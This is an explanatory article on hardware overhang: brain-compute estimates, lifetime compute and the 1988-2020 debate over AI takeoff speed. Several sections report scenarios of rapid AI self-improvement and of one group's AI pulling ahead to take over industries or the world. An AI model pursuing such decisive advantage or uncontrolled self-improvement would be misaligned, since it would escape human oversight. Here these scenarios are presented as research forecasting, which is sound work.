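# Hardware overhang if brain-like learning from experience needs only a human lifetime of compute

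## What a hardware overhang is and how a lifetime of brain computation is estimated

A hardware overhang exists if, when someone finds the software for a new kind of artificial intelligence, there is already far more computing hardware than it needs. Forecasters mainly use the idea to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do essentially any intellectual work a person can. The human brain is the only general intelligence available for study, and by a common estimate it learns with little computation, doing the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP between birth and adulthood. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. This total is usually called lifetime compute.

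Artificial systems passed that mark some years ago. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Leading models since then have used far more, and the largest clusters of AI chips can now perform 10^24 FLOP in under an hour. But these models learn differently from people. A person reads about four words a second, so someone who read nonstop for thirty years would read roughly four billion words, while leading language models train on trillions. A person also keeps learning from each day's events, whereas a language model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) normally stay fixed once training ends.

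One possible explanation is that the brain has a better learning algorithm than any programmers have written. If so, data centres may already have the hardware for general AI but lack the right algorithm.

### Rival definitions

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the forecasting project AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software for them arrives. The hardware's owners can switch it over to that use, so the number of systems quickly grows from one to many, which might amplify the effect of human-level AI. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful systems are costly and remain rare.

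Not everyone uses this definition. The entry *Computing Overhang* on the discussion forum LessWrong defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers use several incompatible definitions. Its author asked some friends, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, an idea the author thought useless. The post proposes instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By that definition, a company with a warehouse of idle chips has an overhang even without new algorithms.

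The AI Impacts definition fits the case of the brain best, because that case involves a new algorithm used on existing hardware. But the definition covers only the running of AI systems, and lifetime compute is mainly an estimate of what it takes to train one, so the definition has to be extended to include training.

### Training, running and searching

Training compute is the total FLOP that developers spend to produce one trained system. Running compute is the rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), needed to operate one copy of that system at human speed. Search compute is the FLOP that researchers spend on experiments to discover the learning algorithm. Hardware can be abundant for one of these purposes and scarce for another.

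In ordinary machine learning, training a system takes far more computation than using it once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A computer may therefore be powerful enough to run a system but not to train it.

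People learn while they live, so a person's training compute is their running compute per second multiplied by the number of seconds lived. If a machine learned as efficiently from thirty years of experience, or about 10^9 seconds, hardware that completed this training in a day could then run about 11,600 copies at human speed. This number does not depend on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, because that figure cancels. If the machine needed a thousand times as much compute to train, training it in a day would take a thousand times the hardware, which could then run more than eleven million copies. Less efficient training therefore delays the first system and increases the number of copies that could run once it is trained.

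Search compute is the hardest of the three to estimate. One approach is to estimate how much computation evolution used to find the brain's algorithm. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report on when transformative AI might become affordable, gives a median figure of about 10^41 FLOP for all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. Epoch AI explains that this figure assumes about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm. The result is seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above lifetime compute. Researchers need not repeat a blind search, since they can study mathematics, working neural networks and the brain itself, so 10^41 looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. Still, the world could quite possibly have plenty of hardware to train a brain-like learner but too little to discover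 one by trial and error.

### Counting operations in a brain

Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than thirty experts. The question was how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain performs. The method that carries most weight in the answer counts signals between cells. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, which act on other neurons across junctions called synapses. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

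(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The synapse count is fairly conventional. The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith defends the lower rate mainly by pointing to how much energy spikes use. By one 2003 calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

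The last factor is the most open to argument. A spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which a computer can represent with one addition, or one FLOP. The allowance of up to 100 leaves room for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect changes over some milliseconds. The computer must also work out whether each neuron fires. Standard models of that step use between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, so the total for about 10^11 neurons falls in the same range. Carlsmith thinks other channels of communication, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the non-neuronal cells known as glia, probably add little, because most are slower, less precisely targeted or less clearly involved in performing tasks.

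The estimate includes learning, as it must to support any claim about a lifetime. Many of the brain's lasting changes happen much less often than spikes do, which suggests that learning adds only modestly to the compute. Known learning rules don't need much compute either. Gradient descent, the method behind present neural networks, adjusts each connection in the direction that reduces error, and it takes about twice as much compute as running the same network without learning. Three of the experts, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured figures of about that size. But neuroscience has no agreed account of how the brain learns, and Carlsmith allows that the brain's method may be unlike any known model. The compute needed for learning is therefore the least certain part of the estimate, which is a particular problem for the overhang argument because it depends on someone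 finding that method.

Several independent methods serve as checks. One scales up an artificial system that does part of a brain's job. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2, run at ten pictures a second, uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. If it does the work of a small fraction of the visual cortex, the estimate for the whole brain is between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That fraction is little better than a guess, and Carlsmith calls such inputs "very made-up" in a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

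Another check uses the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so at that power the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can stand in for each operation, then matching the brain's work requires at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Several of the experts considered these assumptions safe, though they do not follow from the physics alone. Comparisons of how fast brains and computers move data give lower estimates, from 10^14 FLOP/s or less up to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

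Some evidence suggests a figure well above the central range. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a large artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a single simulated cortical neuron, and at that rate a whole brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the result limited weight, because the network had to predict voltages and individual spikes very exactly, and a smaller one might capture everything that matters for behaviour. That discount seems reasonable, but it depends on which details matter, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

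Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. These figures estimate how much computation would be sufficient, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

### From a second to a lifetime

Carlsmith's estimate stops at operations per second. The rest is multiplication:

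10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The choice of cutoff age has little effect on the estimate. Epoch AI describes a version that counts up to age 32, which is almost exactly 10^9 seconds, and stopping at 18 would cut the total by less than half. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the brain's computation per second. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime.

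Even that range is not meant to cover every possibility. Carlsmith also gives rough probabilities for a narrower question: the least computation needed to run a model with a working part for each neuron and each synapse. The last column below gives the total computation over 10^9 seconds.

| FLOP/s for the model | Carlsmith's probability | Lifetime compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% | below 10^22 |
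| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% | 10^22 to 10^24 |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% | 10^26 to 10^30 |
| Above 10^21 | about 5% | above 10^30 |

So the familiar estimate of 10^24 FLOP is near the middle of a very wide distribution, with about a quarter of the probability above 10^26. If a human lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, PaLM's training used a fortieth of a lifetime's computation, compared with two and a half lifetimes' worth under the 10^24 estimate. If a lifetime takes 10^30 FLOP, a cluster that does 10^24 FLOP an hour would need more than a century to match it.

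The estimate of lifetime computation leaves out the structure that evolution gives a newborn's brain and the memory that a computer would need. A learner that started without comparable structure might need much more than a lifetime's computation to catch up. Ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, a 2017 model, together supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but storing one byte per synapse would take the memory of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them.

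### Experience and imitation

The algorithm would learn from experience, meaning the results of its own actions and observations. Imitation learning instead trains a system to reproduce human examples. Cotra describes a clear case of imitation in TabNine, a 2019 tool that completes programmers' code. Its training data consisted of about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub, all written by people who could already program. It learned by predicting each next fragment of text from the fragments before it.

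AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go solely from the outcomes of 4.9 million games it played against itself. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would finish about 110,000. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned from experience, but by human standards it had low sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning, since a computer can play it at any speed and every game ends with a clear result. A brain-like algorithm, in the sense that matters for the overhang, would work on the brain's principles and learn from about as much experience as a person has, including in work where results come slowly and are hard to score.

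The two kinds of learning overlap in practice. Children constantly copy adults. Cotra sketched a customer-service program that would learn to predict ordinary text, then learn to predict the replies of human staff, and then improve through ratings of its own calls. Developers now train leading language models through a similar sequence of imitation and practice.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for an overhang runs as follows:

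1. The human brain shows that about 10^24 FLOP of learning is enough for general intelligence, given the right algorithm.
2. Researchers can find that algorithm, or one about as efficient, and run it on computer chips.
3. Chips that can perform far more than 10^24 FLOP in a practical length of time already exist.
4. Therefore the missing algorithm is what holds AGI back, and the hardware for it is already in place.

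Carlsmith does not draw this conclusion, and warns that creating the right software may be extremely hard even with computers powerful enough to run it.

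## 1988 to 2010: the expectation that cheap hardware would come before the software

Long before it was plausible, some researchers believed that AI had enough hardware and lacked only the right program. In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that what was missing was theory. He joked that the necessary breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was McCarthy's student at the time, recalls McCarthy's position as the orthodox view. Those computers did about a million operations a second, a billionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

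### Moravec's estimates

Moravec came to the opposite conclusion from practical work. A program that judged depth from pairs of camera images ran far too slowly on the laboratory's mainframe, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does. In 1974 Moravec compared switching events in the brain with those in circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second. In the 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the brain and thought engineers could close the gap in ten years, though this would have taken a crash programme on the scale of the Moon landings, which nobody funded.

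For the book *Mind Children* (1988) Moravec started again from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is well understood, and robot vision programs do something similar, so it offers a conversion rate between tissue and computing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out a later version of the sum. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

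100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second for the retina

10^9 × 100,000 (the brain's volume relative to the retina's) = 10^14 instructions per second for the brain

The 1988 version scaled up by neuron count instead of volume and gave 10^13. Moravec then extrapolated the historical fall in computing costs and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that level by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he had raised the target tenfold, but prices were falling faster, and he now forecast that a $1,000 machine would reach it in the 2020s.

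Anders Sandberg, who later worked on the future of AI at Oxford, objected in a published exchange about the 1998 paper that the retina might not be typical of the brain. He counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec believed that computer performance was by then doubling every year, and at that pace a hundredfold error would shift the forecast date by less than seven years. The hardware forecast has held up fairly well. By 2017 a single V100 chip roughly matched Moravec's figure for the brain, although it cost far more than $1,000.

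### Would the software follow?

Moravec expected software to keep up with hardware because he concluded from AI's history that computing power set the pace of progress. Between 1960 and 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about one million instructions per second, because budgets shrank as fast as machines got cheaper, and progress was poor. Once the available power began to double every year, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

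The economist Robin Hanson disputed this reading in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that Moravec's examples came from chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those problems needed fast computers. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Faster machines might not help much with such problems, so the examples could not show that hardware was the limit for intelligence in general.

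Moravec replied with a small model. It assumes that human-level AI needs 100 trillion instructions per second, that a workstation starts at 100 million, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with a workstation each would have powerful enough machines in year 20. If their funder kept only ten and spent the savings on supercomputers for them, the hardware would be ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. So in the model, cheap hardware doesn't guarantee the software, which also takes many people and some luck. Hanson noted that the model lacked a formula for how discoveries depend on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop work and hire millions of them on the day the hardware became cheap.

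Moravec gave a reason to think the search was feasible. He argued that evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", counting the failures, and that engineers had already retraced much of the route. This is an argument about search compute, though he never converted it into a number of operations. Another participant, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, went further and guessed that reprogrammable chips could give an affordable 1998 computer the power of Deep Blue, the machine that had beaten the world chess champion. If so, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" programming.

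None of these figures includes training. Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second is the speed needed to run a mind that already knows what an adult knows. Moravec expected factories to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own processors, and then copy the results into each robot. But the paper doesn't estimate how much training a humanlike mind would take. If it took thirty years of experience and the program learned as efficiently as a person, the total would be about 10^23 instructions. A $1,000 machine just fast enough to run the mind would need thirty years to train it, while the factory supercomputer would need about twelve days. If the program learned a thousand times less efficiently, the supercomputer would need thirty years too. The date when a cheap computer can run a mind is therefore a poor guide to when anyone could produce one.

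### Solomonoff and Vinge

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, had already treated software as the main obstacle in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985). He listed the milestones that AI would have to pass and called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck. The theory might take one to fifty years, he thought, with two to twenty-five much more likely. He expected machines that could improve themselves and read English within five or ten years after that, and machines with roughly human ability in science and mathematics a few years later.

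Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. He expected training the first very intelligent machine to be expensive but training the next to cost little, because its owner could copy the first machine's memory. Moravec's dates leave out this distinction. Solomonoff expected ten thousand duplicates within about ten years of the first machine, roughly matching the world's computer scientists.

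Solomonoff then modelled what those machines would do to computing itself. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with today's community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money buys machines. In the second, the price of computing falls faster when the community is larger, and *A* is set so that a community of constant size doubles *x* every four years. Together, the equations make *c* infinite after a finite time, which is about eleven years if a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of a human-sized community. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase within those eleven years was very likely.

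The ten-year wait for duplicates depends heavily on when the theory arrives. At Solomonoff's prices, ten thousand machines would have cost about $3 billion in 2005, near the early end of the forecast. If human-level software came in 2045, they would cost about $3 million, and a single laboratory could buy them all at once. Solomonoff does not mention it, but his figures already imply a hardware overhang.

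In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, based on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He wrote that the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it, because they would think they were only adjusting some parameters. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, his forecast could fail because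 hardware progress might level off before any machine became self-aware.

### Why a late arrival would be sharper

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, of a research group called the Singularity Institute, and Sandberg based an argument about speed on this order of events. They begin with reasoning they attribute to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. Hardware more powerful than a brain will become cheap within a few decades, the software will probably follow within two decades of that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The attribution fits Moravec best, since Solomonoff thought the software depended on a theory that might come early or late regardless of hardware progress.

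Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, and Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, largely agrees with them. Faster computers had clearly helped in chess, vision and text processing, but better software often brought larger gains. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without comparable growth in machine intelligence. Sandberg argued that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten.

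The next step in the argument is to compare two cases. In both, more hardware makes an AI program more useful, because its owner can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.

If hardware is the last thing to arrive, researchers already know how to write the program and are waiting for a machine big enough to run it. The first human-level AI will then take up about the largest machine anyone can afford, leaving little hardware for copies. Whatever the AI achieves, it will get more hardware only as fast as the industry can supply it.

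If the software comes last, computers will have passed the power of a brain years earlier and kept getting cheaper while researchers looked for the missing insight. Once someone finds it, existing machines can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a few very fast ones. If those copies can improve AI further, the takeoff (the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it) could be abrupt.

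So people who are optimistic about software should expect AI to arrive early and advance at first at the pace of hardware progress, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and suddenly. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently predict a late but smooth arrival.

To see roughly how large the effect is, suppose the hardware to run one human-level mind costs $1 million in year 0, its price halves every two years, and the budget stays the same.

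| Software arrives | Hardware price per mind | Copies for $1 million | Copies for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Year 10 | $31,250 | 32 | 3,200 |
| Year 20 | about $977 | 1,024 | 102,400 |

By year 20, a million dollars buys 1,024 copies regardless of when the software arrived. If it arrived early, people have had twenty years to adapt as the number grew from one copy to two, then four, and so on. If it arrives in year 20, a thousand copies can start running on the day the software first works.

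The owner could instead use all the hardware to run one fast mind. At 1,024 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about eight and a half hours, provided the work could be divided among that many processors. Shulman's colleague Anna Salamon, who emphasized speed, argued that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time anyone has designed it, there may be hardware to run it far faster than human thought (Salamon 2011).

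The table counts only the hardware for running minds, which makes an early arrival look gentler than it would be, because the machines that train a mind can then run many copies of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point. Even if a program learned as efficiently as a person, giving it thirty years of experience in one year would take $30 million of hardware in year 0, enough to run thirty copies afterwards. Shulman and Sandberg's contrast between early and late arrivals is therefore strongest if training takes little more hardware than running.

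Sandberg considered the sudden case more dangerous. Few people would be prepared after decades of disappointment, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and whoever built them first would have a large advantage and a motive to cut corners. The available remedies were weak. Governments could build institutions in advance for an event that most people thought unlikely, or slow the progress of chips, which Sandberg doubted anyone would want. Researchers could try to solve the software problem sooner, but they were presumably trying already. Sandberg had more hope for brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a detailed model of it on a computer. Emulations would appear gradually if the hardware arrived last, but if the neuroscience arrived last, there would again be a hardware overhang.

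### A brain in a box in a basement

A large stock of cheap hardware gives one group a decisive lead only if that group has an algorithm that others lack. In blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also worked at the Singularity Institute, debated whether that could happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

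In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) began with an overhang, writing that hardware had run so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". Self-improvement would add to the jolt. If a fixed group of programmers improves an AI at a steady rate *m*, its ability after time *t* is *y* = *mt*. If the AI does the improving, and does it better as it gets smarter, then d*y*/d*t* = *my* and its ability grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought such a process would either fizzle out or explode, and was unlikely to move at a pace people could comfortably follow. One reader correctly replied that *m* can take any value, so the equation alone does not distinguish fast growth from slow. Ability that doubles every thirty years also grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky did not estimate *m*.

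Yudkowsky relied more on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share most of their DNA, but only humans do science, which suggested to him that general intelligence might appear once a last component was in place. In the 2011 debate, this idea became the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, which the researcher Steven Byrnes revived in 2025. In this scenario, a small team combines a few key insights into a working AI. It reads freely from the internet, quickly absorbs what civilisation took thousands of years to learn, and pulls ahead of everyone else.

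Hanson answered with the history of tools. He considered a company that plans to improve its own tools, use them to make better tools, and keep them all private until it can take over most industries. He thought the nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team was decades ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without having become unusually productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and these come from a wide community of builders and users. A team that keeps its work secret cuts itself off from everyone else's improvements, so it would need an enormous advantage of its own to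 compensate.

Whether intelligence consists of many separate pieces affects the overhang as well as who would win. If it does, programmers can put each piece to use on the available hardware as soon as they find it. They would then use the surplus hardware gradually, in a long series of partly capable systems, rather than all at once after a single discovery. AI would arrive late and smoothly, the combination Sandberg found hard to defend.

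Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was conflating two questions: whether a vastly more powerful design was possible, and whether one group would get it first. Hanson accepted that such a design was possible, and even agreed that a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could take over the world. They disagreed about how anyone would arrive at such a design. When Hanson observed that decades of fast computers had not overwhelmingly changed economic growth, Yudkowsky replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not the brain's algorithm. Hanson doubted that the brain had a single algorithm. He thought it contained a great many, and that humans had overtaken chimpanzees mainly by passing on culture.

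Neither side had enough evidence at the time to settle this. Engelbart's failure is only one case, and his tools still left the thinking to people. Human evolution is also a single case, and it took far longer than a research project.

Hanson did concede that one technology, brain emulation, could bring sudden change. An emulation produces nothing useful until it is correct, but then it can do whatever the scanned person could do, and its owner can copy it at will. If computing were already cheap when the first emulation worked, its owner could quickly make many fast copies. Hanson called this a computing cost overhang. He thought it relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when the scanning and modelling were ready. A brain-like learning algorithm would create the same risk if it were nearly useless until its last part was in place.

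## 2014 to 2020: the first tests of whether an overhang produces a jump

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the overhang part of a general theory of how fast AI would improve. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out the theory's central formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

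Hardware was one of several reasons Bostrom gave why recalcitrance might be low around human level. Once a program works, its owner can get more out of it without new research by running it on more or faster machines. A hardware surplus therefore lowers recalcitrance from when the software works until the surplus is used up. A thousandfold surplus allows about ten doublings, after which the owner has to wait for new chips. Extra copies of the program can also work on AI design, which raises optimisation power.

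Bostrom thought it highly likely that the passage to superintelligence would take somewhere between minutes and a few years. In one numerical example, a constant human effort has been doubling a system's ability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence. Then the system begins to help. If *I* is 1 when it contributes as much as its human designers, this equation reproduces Bostrom's figures:

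d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*) × *I*

The term in brackets is the combined effort of humans and machine. The second *I* comes from dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/*I*, and *k* is set so that the humans alone would double *I* every 18 months. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18. The equation has no term for a stockpile of idle hardware. In it, improvement keeps getting easier forever, whereas idle hardware makes improvement easier only for a limited stretch, so someone can believe in a sudden jump from an overhang without believing in this explosion.

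### Christiano's case for gradual change

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gave the most influential reply. Christiano observed that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly less intelligent one. That earlier system would bring almost as much growth and military power, so it would already have transformed the world by the time the best one arrived.

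If a mediocre AI can earn more from a chip than the chip's present use does, the AI's owners will buy or rent the chip. When a better AI arrives, it replaces the mediocre one on chips already doing similar work, so the surplus of idle hardware has already been shrinking. Christiano argued similarly about the cost of training that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could "merely radically transform the world" and earn enormous profits for six months.

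Christiano proposed a test to separate the two views. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At the 3% he took as normal, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He thought a slow takeoff more likely but still gave a fast one about one chance in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

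Most of the essay responds to specific arguments for a jump. Yudkowsky had compared humans with chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy, so that ability could appear abruptly as a by-product, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness, which should therefore grow more smoothly. Another argument was that AI might become able to learn anything once it crossed some threshold. Christiano answered that if this ability is so valuable, designers will accept higher costs or slower programs to get it early, and its first versions will be weak. He also thought it unlikely that a single missing ingredient would produce a jump, because such cases seemed uncommon in history and AI had so far depended relatively little on key insights. Finally, he expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to arrive before AI that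 was great at it.

A day before Christiano's essay appeared, AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a list of such arguments with similar replies. One argument is that hardware abundant enough for researchers to find a design would be more than enough to train it and run many copies. AI Impacts replied that the maker of a new audio player can copy it onto millions of machines at once, yet little changes because those machines already had a slightly inferior player. Human-level software that appeared suddenly in 2018 would have spread fast and changed a great deal, but only because it would have been a large advance over existing software. On this account, an overhang can amplify a jump that has some other cause but cannot produce one alone.

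That reply leaves open whether the software itself could improve suddenly. One argument that it could is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm. AI Impacts thought this argument was weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are rare. It would have found the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

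In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky disputed the inference that a "slightly worse" precursor would be "almost as useful". He argued that a precursor may contain 95% of the ideas and have far less than 10% of the effect. Besides chimpanzees, he gave the example of Bitcoin, since no currency with most of its ideas carried a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Another example was a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, and grows if it leads to 1.001. With an overhang, he added, whoever assembled the parts of a working mind could make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many chips. He also objected to the economic test, because regulation might keep weaker AI from doubling world output however capable it was. That objection is sound, so a failed test would not by itself prove that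 the technology had jumped.

Christiano agreed that sudden improvement is easier in a field where people have spent little. But he expected companies to be spending perhaps trillions of dollars on AI and its hardware before the decisive systems arrived, leaving few cheap improvements for a newcomer to find. He thought the chance of a jump depended mainly on whether developers build the first version of a technology before or after it would be "a really really big deal", and that they usually build it somewhat before. He did allow one route to an abrupt takeoff, in which people refuse, or are unable, to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day become willing. So he accepted that unused capability can take effect all at once when something has prevented its gradual use.

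A brain-like algorithm might be such an obstacle to gradual use. Even if ordinary AI filled every data centre, the chips could still be running software far less efficient than the brain's. Christiano's argument would then require that early, incomplete versions of the new algorithm could compete with ordinary AI. Ryan Greenblatt's later version of the gradualist case has the same requirement. When a reader of the 2018 essay suggested that a new kind of algorithm might suddenly make typical problems a hundred times cheaper to solve, Christiano replied that he knew of no example with much economic impact, and that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common.

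### Jumps in the history of technology

Meanwhile, AI Impacts had been collecting historical cases. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace reports on 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and estimated how many more years that trend would have taken to reach the record. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and robust if, in Grace's judgment, no plausible reading of the earlier trend would have predicted it.

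Explosives show how the measure works. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives improved fourfold, from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. At the earlier rate, explosives would have taken more than five thousand years to reach that level. The result can depend heavily on the curve used for the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the trend was already accelerating towards a vertical line, as it seemed to be.

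Ten events produced large, robust jumps. Another five produced robust jumps equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress, and 48 more produced jumps in trends too unclear for the jumps to mean much. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average. These proportions are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested they might contain jumps. In a typical trend, the chance of a large jump in any given year was about 0.1%.

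Three of the case histories come close to an overhang, although Grace did not sort the ten events by whether their ingredients had been available but unused.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly some 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Long-range missiles followed the same pattern in the late 1950s. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. When rockets reached that speed, the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds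 could have predicted this. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one until Germany set out to frighten Parisians.

In these cases the delay came from range, speed or demand. The closest parallel to a missing insight is the discovery of high-temperature superconductors. A superconductor is a material that conducts electricity without resistance when cold enough, and physicists understood their theory to rule this out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 two researchers who had abandoned the usual metal alloys found superconduction at around that temperature in a ceramic. The next year a related ceramic, made from ordinary chemicals, superconducted at over 90 degrees. A slightly worse version came first, as Christiano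 would predict, but it gave only about a year's warning.

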